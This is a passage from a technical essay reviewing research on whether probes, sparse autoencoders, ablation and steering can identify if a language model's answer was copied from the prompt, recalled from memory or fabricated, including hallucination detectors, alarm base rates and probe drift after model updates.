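Random subsets help when a prompt repeats information. Suppose the model has no stored information about the Velmar Tower, but two sentences in the prompt place it in Paris. Let the left side of the equation, the log-odds of "Paris", be 4 if at least one sentence is present and −4 if neither is. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, because the other remains in the prompt. A fit to all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 4.

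If the question is about the Eiffel Tower, however, the log-odds stay near 4 in all four combinations and both weights are about 0. The model's memory acts like another copy of the sentence that editing the prompt can't remove. *TracLLM* (2025) extends attribution to long prompts, and *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all the leave-one-out scores, but both have the same limitation because they still vary only the prompt.

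Trinh and colleagues also varied the weights by training models further on some of the documents. They compared how four ablation-type methods ranked the same segments before and after training. In Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues regard this as a failure, because a segment that supports the answer should keep its score when the model also learns the fact. But if the score is meant to measure necessity, it should fall once the model can answer without the segment. The methods may therefore be measuring necessity as intended, but someone checking for supporting evidence needs a different measure.

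Their results also show how much necessity and sufficiency can differ. In Llama 3 8B before the training, keeping only the top segment chosen by one method, TokenShapley, preserved 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing only that segment reduced the gain by just 6%, presumably because other segments contained similar information.

Ablation is therefore a good standard for judging an internal signal when the model doesn't know the fact. If deleting a passage makes the answer disappear, the signal should attribute the answer to the prompt. When the model does know the fact, researchers would have to compare the signal separately with the results of deleting the passage and of replacing it, and a signal that agreed with one would often disagree with the other.

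### A label, a share or a series of steps

A single label is well defined when only one source could have supplied the answer, as AttriWiki tries to ensure. When both could have, the obvious alternative is to give each source a share of the credit. Shapley values do this by adding the sources in every possible order and averaging how much each one changes the result. *TracLLM* describes them as a way to overcome limitations of leave-one-out.

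If we treat the prompt and memory as the two sources, this method gives each a half in the Eiffel Tower case, because whichever comes first supplies the whole answer. It also gives each a half in the railway station case, where whichever comes last completes the answer. The scores therefore don't distinguish an answer that needs only one of the sources from an answer that needs both. Someone deciding whether to correct a document or the model's memory needs that distinction, which separate scores for necessity, sufficiency and control would preserve.

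Attribution can also describe smaller parts of an answer. To get the station's opening year, the model recalls 1890, takes "ten years" from the prompt and adds the two. Each step has a clearer source than the final "1900". Abbas and colleagues found some support for working at this finer level. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages separated their two classes with an average AUROC of 0.79 at the disputed word, but only 0.67 to 0.70 over the whole sentence. They caution that even the better score reflects what the model knew more than what it used.

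Dividing an answer into steps wouldn't settle the Eiffel Tower case, which has one step and two sources. It is most accurate to say that either source was enough and that the prompt would have prevailed in a conflict. Steps are also easiest to attribute when the model writes them out, although the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. If the model replies only "1900", researchers would have to find the steps in its hidden states.

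## Is a signal reading the source, or something that accompanies it?

Researchers can rarely change where a model's answer comes from without changing something else. If they add a passage so that the model can copy "1890", they usually also put those digits and a relevant text in the context, and raise the model's confidence. A detector trained on such examples may respond to any of these changes instead of the answer's source. The table lists the main confounds, with a control for each.

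| Property | Why it goes with the source | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A passage in the prompt | Copying needs one, and recall often happens without one | Put a passage in every prompt |
| The answer's words in the prompt | A copied answer usually appears there word for word | For recalled answers, plant the words in an unrelated sentence. For copied ones, give the answer in another form, such as "the year after 1889" |
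| A familiar name | Models mostly recall facts about well-known subjects | Use equally familiar names in both classes |
| Confidence | An explicit statement leaves little doubt, while a fabrication often has many rivals | Compare answers to which the model gave similar probabilities |
| Question type | Models know more about countries than about small towns | Ask the same questions in both classes, and test on types absent from training |
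| Answer length | Copied phrases may be longer than recalled names | Use the same answers in both classes |

AttriWiki put a passage in every prompt, and Brink and colleagues used decoy passages to test for repeated words, but their training examples don't separate familiarity from source. The list of properties that usually go with copying also omits the passage's relevance to the question.

### Information that the model doesn't use

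A probe may find real information in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that information to produce its answer. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, attributes this problem to training the probe separately from the language model. The probe's score therefore doesn't depend on what the model does with the information.

Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could sometimes predict the property from the models' hidden states anyway. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's states, and found that removing a property that probes predicted well didn't necessarily hurt performance much. But some probes do find information that affects performance. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe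 for singular and plural verbs to adjust a model's states, and the model then did better on sentences that tested agreement.

For a source detector, however, the model's use of the information is neither necessary nor sufficient. Copying could leave a trace that no later layer uses, and the trace would still be good evidence of copying. The relevance of a passage probably helps determine whether a model copies, but a probe that detects relevance will be wrong whenever the model has a relevant passage and answers from memory.

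### What control tasks add

A probe can also succeed by memorizing its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that assigned one of 45 parts of speech to each word, using hidden states from an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorizing which word had which. They then calculated

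selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network matched the linear probe on the real task, but it could have got most of its score by memorizing words. This is a good argument for linear probes, and it is consistent with AttriWiki's decoy test, where the neural network did much worse than the linear probe.

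Selectivity also has problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* argues that the control task is unnatural because "love", for example, must be either a noun or a verb everywhere. In *Probing via Prompting (2022)*, a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

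A control task of this kind detects memorization but not confounding, which is its main limitation for source probes. Because familiarity is present in hidden states, a probe that detected familiarity instead of source would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would look highly selective.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* has a better control for this. Its probes used hidden states from different positions in a chain of reasoning, and position alone helped to predict the label. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, trained a control probe on the shuffled labels, and subtracted its AUROC from that of the real probe. The difference, which position can't explain, was positive for all 50 main probes and averaged 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

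Researchers could control for familiarity by shuffling the source labels among names that the model recalls equally well. In AttriWiki, the shuffle would leave every label unchanged, because every name the model could recall is labeled "memory" and every other name is labeled "context". The control probe would therefore be identical to the real one. This would show that AttriWiki's main test can't rule out that the probe detects familiarity, though it wouldn't prove that it does.

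### Reading the output instead

A probe also needs to be compared with simply reading the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, made this comparison for correctness, not source. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 problems, each with a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, usually a switch between positive and negative. The model answered "YES" every time, so it was right half the time. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

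Villuri and colleagues then looked at the scores from which the model chose its answer. They calculated the margin

m = score of "YES" − score of "NO".

The margin was above zero on every problem, which is why the model always answered "YES". But it was usually higher for valid conclusions, and it separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887 without any probe. Raising the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other logical structures increased the model's accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. Most of what the probe had found was therefore already in the output scores.

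The probe's advantage nearly disappeared in larger models.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Difference (95% interval) | 0.076 (0.057 to 0.096) | 0.010 (0.001 to 0.019) | 0.008 (0.000 to 0.019) |
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

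The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither "YES" nor "NO". Reading the margin avoids that problem too.

Some of the probe's success came from how plausible a conclusion looked by itself. In the 0.6B model, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.962 to 0.817, which is still high. When the invalid conclusion used the same words in different roles, removing the premises lowered it much more, from 0.915 to 0.592.

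To eliminate plausibility altogether, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it would end up at a given position. Every wrong position was the right answer to another problem, so the position gave no clue. On problems with two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. On those with four to six, they scored 0.581 and 0.538. Hidden states had an advantage here when the model could partly solve the problem, although neither signal was strong.

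The results were worse for probes when the models wrote conclusions themselves. Villuri and colleagues built a baseline from ten features of the visible answer, including its length, format and completeness. When two other language models judged the correctness of the 4B model's answers, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, compared with 0.818 and 0.837 for the probes. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize without access to hidden states. With cruder labels based on keywords, the baseline and the probes were about equal, at 0.870 and 0.856.

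These experiments show how much a probe's score can overstate what we gain from hidden states. They don't show that source probes fail, and they used only artificial problems in English and models with at most 8 billion weights. Researchers rarely test source probes against the kind of baseline these experiments used. AttriWiki's text-only classifiers received only the passage, whereas a fair baseline would use the whole prompt, the answer, and the answer's length and probability. No pair of output scores corresponds directly to "prompt" and "memory", but researchers could ask the model which source it used and compare its scores for those two words.

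Matched pairs can rule out some rival explanations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether its final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in those tokens. But on 1,164 new questions, confidence and simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did.

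Kirin then compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question to hold difficulty constant. The probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. If the pairs are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 64% to 84%, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. However, a language model trained to read the same text did about as well, so the hidden states may have added little information beyond the text itself.

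### SAE latents and random baselines

A search through tens of thousands of SAE latents is likely to find one that separates almost any two groups. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested how much such findings depend on what an SAE has learned in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping parts of them at or near random values. In one version, the latents' directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third version fixed the patterns that activate each latent and let the SAE learn only the thresholds and directions.

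The restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on standard tests. In the results Korznikov and colleagues highlight, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 on how well people or models can describe what a latent responds to, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting a concept from latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact without changing others.

"Random" is too strong a description of the second version, though. Let r be a latent's starting direction and t a useful direction at right angles to it, both with length 1. The direction

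d = 0.8r + 0.6t

satisfies the restriction and still has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with t, so the SAE has plenty of room to learn. On fact editing, the two stricter versions scored only about 0.6. But when the test used just the single latent that best predicted a concept, SAEs with completely fixed directions matched ordinary ones in one setting, at 0.70. That test is the closest to the search for entity latents. Even those SAEs could learn when each latent should fire, so the result isn't pure chance either.

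Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they reproduced 71% of the variation in the states. An SAE can therefore approximate a hidden state well without finding the features that make it up. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs.

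The entity latents separated known from unknown names on new examples, so that finding wasn't due to chance. But Ferrando and colleagues compared steering with these latents to steering with random latents from the same SAE. A harder test would repeat the whole search in one of the restricted SAEs and steer with the best latent found there.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and recommends starting with a well-tuned probe on the original hidden states when researchers already know what they want to predict. In one case it describes, sparse autoencoder (SAE) classifiers seemed better than ordinary probes, but much of the advantage disappeared once the ordinary probes could combine states from several tokens. In another, researchers steered a Llama model to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated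 from average hidden states scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for one calculated from SAE latents, although the two methods used different layers.

An answer's source is a known target, so by this advice an SAE should have to outperform a linear probe or offer something else. An SAE can still help researchers see what a detector responds to, as it did in RAGLens.

### What steering proves

Even when steering along a direction changes an answer, that direction may not normally affect the answer, especially if the steering is as strong as in Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. Strong steering can also damage the model's other abilities, and a damaged model may switch from one source to another for reasons unrelated to what the direction represents. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with others of the same size, using values that occur naturally, and measuring unrelated effects.

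SAE experiments need one more precaution. If researchers replace a hidden state with the SAE's approximation of it, they lose whatever the SAE failed to capture. They can avoid this by adding only the intended change to the original state:

h′ = h + Σ (z′_i − z_i) d_i,

where z_i and z′_i are the strengths of latent i before and after the edit.

Natural values don't remove every problem. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, and a simplified version needs only two numbers. Suppose the first is −1 when a model recalls and +1 when it copies, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, but the model would copy if it rose to 1. Along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2, the value u·h separates recall from copying perfectly. If we take a state from recall and set u·h to its value during copying, we get

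h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1),

and the model copies. The probe works and so does the steering, but the steering acts through the second number, which plays no part in ordinary copying. The value of u·h was natural, but the complete state wasn't.

A failed edit also proves little, because a model may have several routes to the same answer, so that removing one changes nothing. Kirin's attempts to improve answers by steering along probe-derived directions all failed, even though related probes could predict which answers were right.

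The effects of copying are also harder to recognize than those of recall. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual SAE features from Gemma 2 2B across many prompts and recorded how the scores of possible next words changed. Features associated with copying or following rules in the prompt mostly had effects with no consistent direction, while features associated with facts about cities more often had structured effects, though usually along several directions.

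This makes sense if a copying feature helps promote whichever word the prompt supplies. A steering test for source should therefore check whether the answer moves between the passage's value and the stored one, not whether steering makes particular words more likely. However, the comparison is uneven because Hoang and colleagues selected the factual and copying features differently. In one SAE, they had 12,900 factual features but only 5 for the simplest copying task.

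### A test that separates source from its companions

Trinh and colleagues tested for source using only questions that a model could answer without context after further training but not before. Researchers could use the same approach to separate an answer's source from the properties that accompany it.

They would invent several thousand towers and train a model on the same number of sentences about each, so that all the names were about equally familiar. The sentences would include an opening year for only some of the towers, chosen at random. Each test prompt would contain a passage about one tower and ask when it opened. The table shows the cases to collect, with 1890 standing for any year.

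| Opening year in the weights | Opening year in the passage | 1890 elsewhere in the passage | Model's answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | None | Yes, as the architect's year of birth | 1890 | Memory |
| None | 1890 | No | 1890 | Prompt |
| 1902 | 1890 | No | 1890 | Prompt |
| 1890 | 1902 | Yes, as the architect's year of birth | 1890 | Memory |
| 1890 | None | No | 1890 | Memory |
| None | None | No | 1890 | Neither |

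The question and the answer are the same in every row, so a probe can't use question type or answer length to identify the source. A probe that searched the passage for "1890" would misclassify the first row. One that detected a stored year would misclassify the third, and one that detected an opening year in the passage would misclassify the fourth. The third and fourth rows both contain a contradiction but have different sources, so detecting the contradiction wouldn't be enough to identify the source.

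To check the labels, the researchers would give the same prompts to a second copy of the model, trained on everything except the opening years. If it also answered "1890" in a memory row, they would discard that example, because the answer could be a guess or come from the architect's year of birth. To control for confidence, they would shuffle the labels among answers with similar probabilities and subtract the resulting AUROC, as in the test for position. They would also avoid putting the same tower in both the training and test sets.

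A classifier that sees the prompt and answer could do very well on the first four rows by checking whether the passage gives 1890 as the opening year. A high probe score there would show that the probe avoids several shortcuts, but not that the task requires hidden states. The last two rows test that better because their prompts and answers look alike and chance determined which towers had a stored year, so the visible text doesn't show which answers came from memory. If a probe could still separate memory from fabrication at equal confidence, and also classified the third row correctly, familiarity and the presence of a stored year would no longer be good explanations for its performance.

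The table leaves out prompts where the passage and the weights give the same year, because neither label alone would be right. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with real facts, since a model may recall facts learned in a short period of extra training differently from those learned throughout its original training.

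## How well do the signals work in ordinary use?

Most experiments so far asked a model for one fact, such as a year or a capital city. Chatbot users often want several paragraphs, sometimes over several turns and with retrieved documents in the prompt. One reply can mix copied, recalled and invented details, so a detector has to find the claims before it can classify them. It also needs a threshold, because users have to decide whether to trust a particular claim. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks claims.

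### From one fact to several paragraphs

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while a model is still writing. They asked five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

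These labels show whether a claim is factually supported, not where the model got it, so a lucky guess would count as supported. A false recall would count as hallucinated, and so would a true detail that the search couldn't confirm.

The labels also contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84% (95% interval roughly 71% to 92%). When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia text, the labelling process caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

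The linear probe reads a hidden state near the end of the network. A second version adds LoRA adapters, small trainable matrices that alter the model's layers. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is the share of hallucinations the LoRA probe caught when it also flagged 10% of the correct cases.

| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Caught at 10% false alarms |
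|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers, general topics | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 72% |
| Long answers, medical | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 95% |
| Mathematical solutions | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 65% |

The probes were clearly better than the uncertainty measures on long answers. Their advantage on trivia is less certain, because in Llama-3.1-8B the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.938 and the linear probe only 0.918. Asking the models whether they had hallucinated worked fairly well on trivia (0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on sentences from long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

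Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 AUROC when tested on short ones. On long answers, probes trained on short ones scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long ones, however many training examples they had. AttriWiki's source probes were trained on single unfinished sentences, so they may also lose accuracy on long answers.

Each model's LoRA probe also worked on text from the other four models, usually scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 of its result on its own model's text. The probe's own model processed the other model's text, so the probe must be judging the text itself, as RAGLens did with other models' summaries.

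### Which tokens carry a claim?

In "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890", the name comes from the user's question and "opened in" would be the same for any year. Only the tokens of the year are in doubt, and averaging over the sentence would dilute their scores. Obeso and colleagues therefore give each entity the highest score of any of its tokens, and train the probe partly on that maximum:

L = (1 − ω) Σ w_i B(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ B(y_s, max p_i), with B(y, p) = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

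The first sum runs over tokens and the second over entities. B increases with the distance between a score p and its label y, which is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The weight w_i is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first the probe has to give a high score to every token of a false "born in 2002", but by the end one high score is enough, so it can give a high score to the "02" alone.

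The disadvantage of a maximum is that longer spans have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each token has a probability f of causing one, and the tokens are independent, the probability for n tokens is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If f is 1%, this is 5% for an entity of 5 tokens (the median length in one of Obeso and colleagues' test sets), 12% for one of 13 tokens, and over 99% for a reply of 500 tokens. The real increase would be slower because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but a threshold chosen for single names is still unlikely to suit whole replies.

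Results also depend on the unit researchers count. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates precision and recall over tokens, so an invented citation of 13 tokens counts 13 times, whereas Obeso and colleagues would count it once.

Taking the maximum score makes sense for detecting fabrication because one invented detail makes a claim unreliable. It makes less sense for identifying the source. If the bridge's opening year comes from a passage and its engineer's name from the model's memory, the highest score would give the whole sentence one label. Scoring the year and the name separately and reporting both would be better.

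Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on entities that Claude had already marked, but in ordinary use the software has to find them. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used one probe on Gemma 3 12B to mark where each claim began and ended, and a second to estimate whether the claim was a hallucination. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked. They then ran both probes on a further-trained version of Gemma as it generated text, with a threshold of 0.7. About 85% of the claims the probes flagged were hallucinations, but they caught only 56% of all hallucinations. The AUROC can't be compared directly with these percentages, so the results don't show how much performance fell, but a detector with a high AUROC can evidently miss almost half the hallucinations at a plausible threshold.

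### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fabricated claims, correctly passes 90% of the others, and 5% of all claims are fabricated. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are fabricated and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 alarms are right, or about 32%. In general,

share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)),

where π is the share of claims that are fabricated, s is the share of fabrications the detector catches and c is the share of other claims it passes.

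Prasad and colleagues' model made about 64 checkable claims per reply. At the rates in this example, such a reply would contain about three fabrications and receive nine flags, six of them false. For 90% of flags to be correct, the detector would have to leave about 99.5% of the non-fabricated claims unflagged.

The detector is still useful, because only 5 of the 860 claims it passes are fabricated. That is 0.6%, compared with 5% before.

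Alarms look more reliable on test sets rich in hallucinations than they would be in ordinary use. The detector in the first row of the table flags 72% of hallucinated entities and 10% of the others. At those rates, 76% of its alarms are right when 30% of entities are hallucinated, but only 27% are right when 5% are hallucinated.

The same correction applies to a probe's scores. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of fabricated and non-fabricated claims gives a claim a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1 that it is fabricated. If only 5% of claims are fabricated in practice, we multiply those odds by 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. The new odds are 9 to 19, so the probability of fabrication is again 32%. This assumes that the probe was well calibrated on its training data and that only the proportions have changed.

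The threshold for checking a claim depends on the effort a check takes, K, and the loss from a missed fabrication, M, measured in the same units. Checking is worthwhile when the corrected probability of fabrication, p, is above K/M. If a check takes one minute and a missed fabrication wastes twenty, any claim with a probability above 5% is worth checking. A system that deletes flagged claims without checking them would need a much higher threshold.

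### Conversations, long prompts and written reasoning

Obeso and colleagues' medical test included only single-turn conversations in English, so its results don't cover longer conversations or other languages. Brzezinka trained and tested familiarity probes in Polish, which doesn't show that a probe trained on English would work in another language.

Instructions can also affect probes. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) compared probes for true and false statements with and without an instruction to judge correctness. On simple factual tasks, adding the instruction made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the original in some layers. Differently worded instructions produced similar directions, so the presence of an instruction seems to matter more than its wording. A system prompt could affect a source probe similarly, but researchers would need to test this.

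Probes trained on short prompts can also do badly on long ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found this with probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Averaging over a long prompt diluted the signal from a short harmful passage, while attention-weighted averages caused too many false alarms. One design that worked better averaged scores within windows of ten tokens and took the highest average.

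These findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, which shows that a developer can run probes on a large live service. But the probes in the study check the user's prompt for misuse, so their deployment isn't evidence that a probe can identify the source of an answer.

Retrieval systems often put many documents in a prompt. A two-way source probe could indicate that an answer came from the prompt, but not which document it came from. Deletion and replacement tests can help identify the document, but running them on every claim would take a lot of compute. In Kramár and colleagues' system, a probe decides the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either classifier alone, although the uncertainty in the error rates was large. A retrieval system could similarly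 run deletion tests only on claims for which the source probe's result was uncertain.

People often use retrieval for events too recent for the model to have learned about. *LUMOS* found that linear probes for correctness scored 71 to 83 on material from a model's training data but only 51 to 64 on questions about later events. The later questions were unusually hard because the set excluded any that a model answered correctly even once in an open-ended test. Even so, a probe that works on familiar material may be much weaker on questions about recent events, where it is most needed.

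Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives a detector more text but not necessarily a better signal. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) found that including the reasoning gave mixed results and sometimes made probes worse. A model can reach the same answer through differently worded steps, so a probe may learn features of the wording.

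Detectors may also rely on the final answer while appearing to judge the reasoning. Zollicoffer and Vu (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested this by replacing each final answer with the correct one while leaving the reasoning unchanged, and separately by removing the steps that announced the answer. They conclude that the main difficulty is separating signals in the reasoning from cues in the answer. A simple scorer based on hedging words, step length and shared vocabulary was competitive with more complex detectors.

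*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead tracks the reasoning as the model writes it. The study covered more than 10,000 chains of reasoning, with hallucinations in about a fifth of the steps, and its detector classified 78% of the chains correctly. The best place to identify a value's source is probably the step where the value first appears, since the final answer may just copy it from there.

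### When the model changes

A linear probe is specific to the model it was trained on. Another model may have hidden states of a different length, and even at the same length, the directions may mean different things. Updating the same model can also change the direction that carries the signal.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured this with probes for harmfulness, high-stakes requests, personal information and refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, it fell that much in only 1% to 3%. Personal-information probes were the most fragile and refusal probes the most stable, so we can't predict from these results how a source probe would do.

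The information usually survived fine-tuning, since new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the cases Duan checked. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a matrix A that maps the new hidden states h′ onto the old ones. The old probe then reads Ah′. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC or reach 0.70 to count as a success.

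Drift can be faster in a model that is still learning. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that a similar map restored them. But *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 to 1.00 for probes trained on an original model and applied unchanged to altered versions. Prasad and colleagues found that their probes for judging corrections worked about equally well on hidden states from before and after reinforcement learning, though they tested this on only one training run. Drift therefore seems to depend on the property being probed and the training, so someone who updates a model has to measure it.

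Measuring AUROC alone isn't enough, because a probe's false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold can change sharply while its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds so that probes for harmful requests flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

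If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but more scores cross the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 15%. For a detector that catches 90% of fabrications, when 5% of claims are fabricated, the same increase would reduce the share of correct alarms from 83% to at most 26%. Shire and Kim brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of their first phase by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts.

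A source probe is harder to maintain because training can change what a model is able to recall. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on mixtures of facts each model already knew and facts it didn't. The more unknown facts the mixture contained, the worse the models did on other factual questions, especially after longer training. Steering with single SAE latents partly restored their accuracy, so the training had apparently made some stored facts harder to recall without erasing them.

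Shire and Kim could reuse their stored examples after an update because a harmless prompt stays harmless. A source probe's labels may not stay correct. The original model may recall that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, while the updated one can no longer recall the year and invents another. Researchers would have to test recall again before using the question to reset a threshold or train a new probe.

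### Which uses can tolerate errors?

A signal that is often wrong can still be useful if acting on it by mistake does little harm. A retrieval system could search again when the signal suggests fabrication, or have the model recheck a relevant passage when the signal suggests it is answering from memory instead. A false alarm would usually only add some time and computing, although a new search may also bring in a misleading document.

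Prasad and colleagues used their probes to prompt corrections while the model wrote. This reduced hallucinations by 58% when combined with further training and a choice among 32 possible corrections, as measured by the same grader that supplied the training labels. Most of the reduction (35 of the 58 points) came from the effect of earlier corrections on the text that followed. The corrections often failed, leaving 42% of detected hallucinations unresolved.

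Declining to answer has a greater drawback, because it loses correct answers as well as wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues stopped Llama-3.3-70B whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without monitoring, the model attempted about 80% of the questions in a difficult factual test and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations required losing about half of the correct answers. They consider this impractical for ordinary users. It might be acceptable when a wrong answer is much worse than none, as with a question about a drug dose, provided the user can ask someone else.

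Certifying a source is different because the application shows readers the label, and they may rely on it instead of opening the cited document. A wrong label can therefore remove the check that would have exposed it. In a case like Air Canada's, a court might want to know whether a chatbot took a false fare rule from the airline's documents or made it up. A probe's average accuracy on test questions can't establish where one disputed answer came from, especially if the airline has since updated the model. The original prompt, the retrieved documents and a copy of the exact model would be more useful, because experts could check whether the rule was in the prompt and rerun the question with passages removed or changed.
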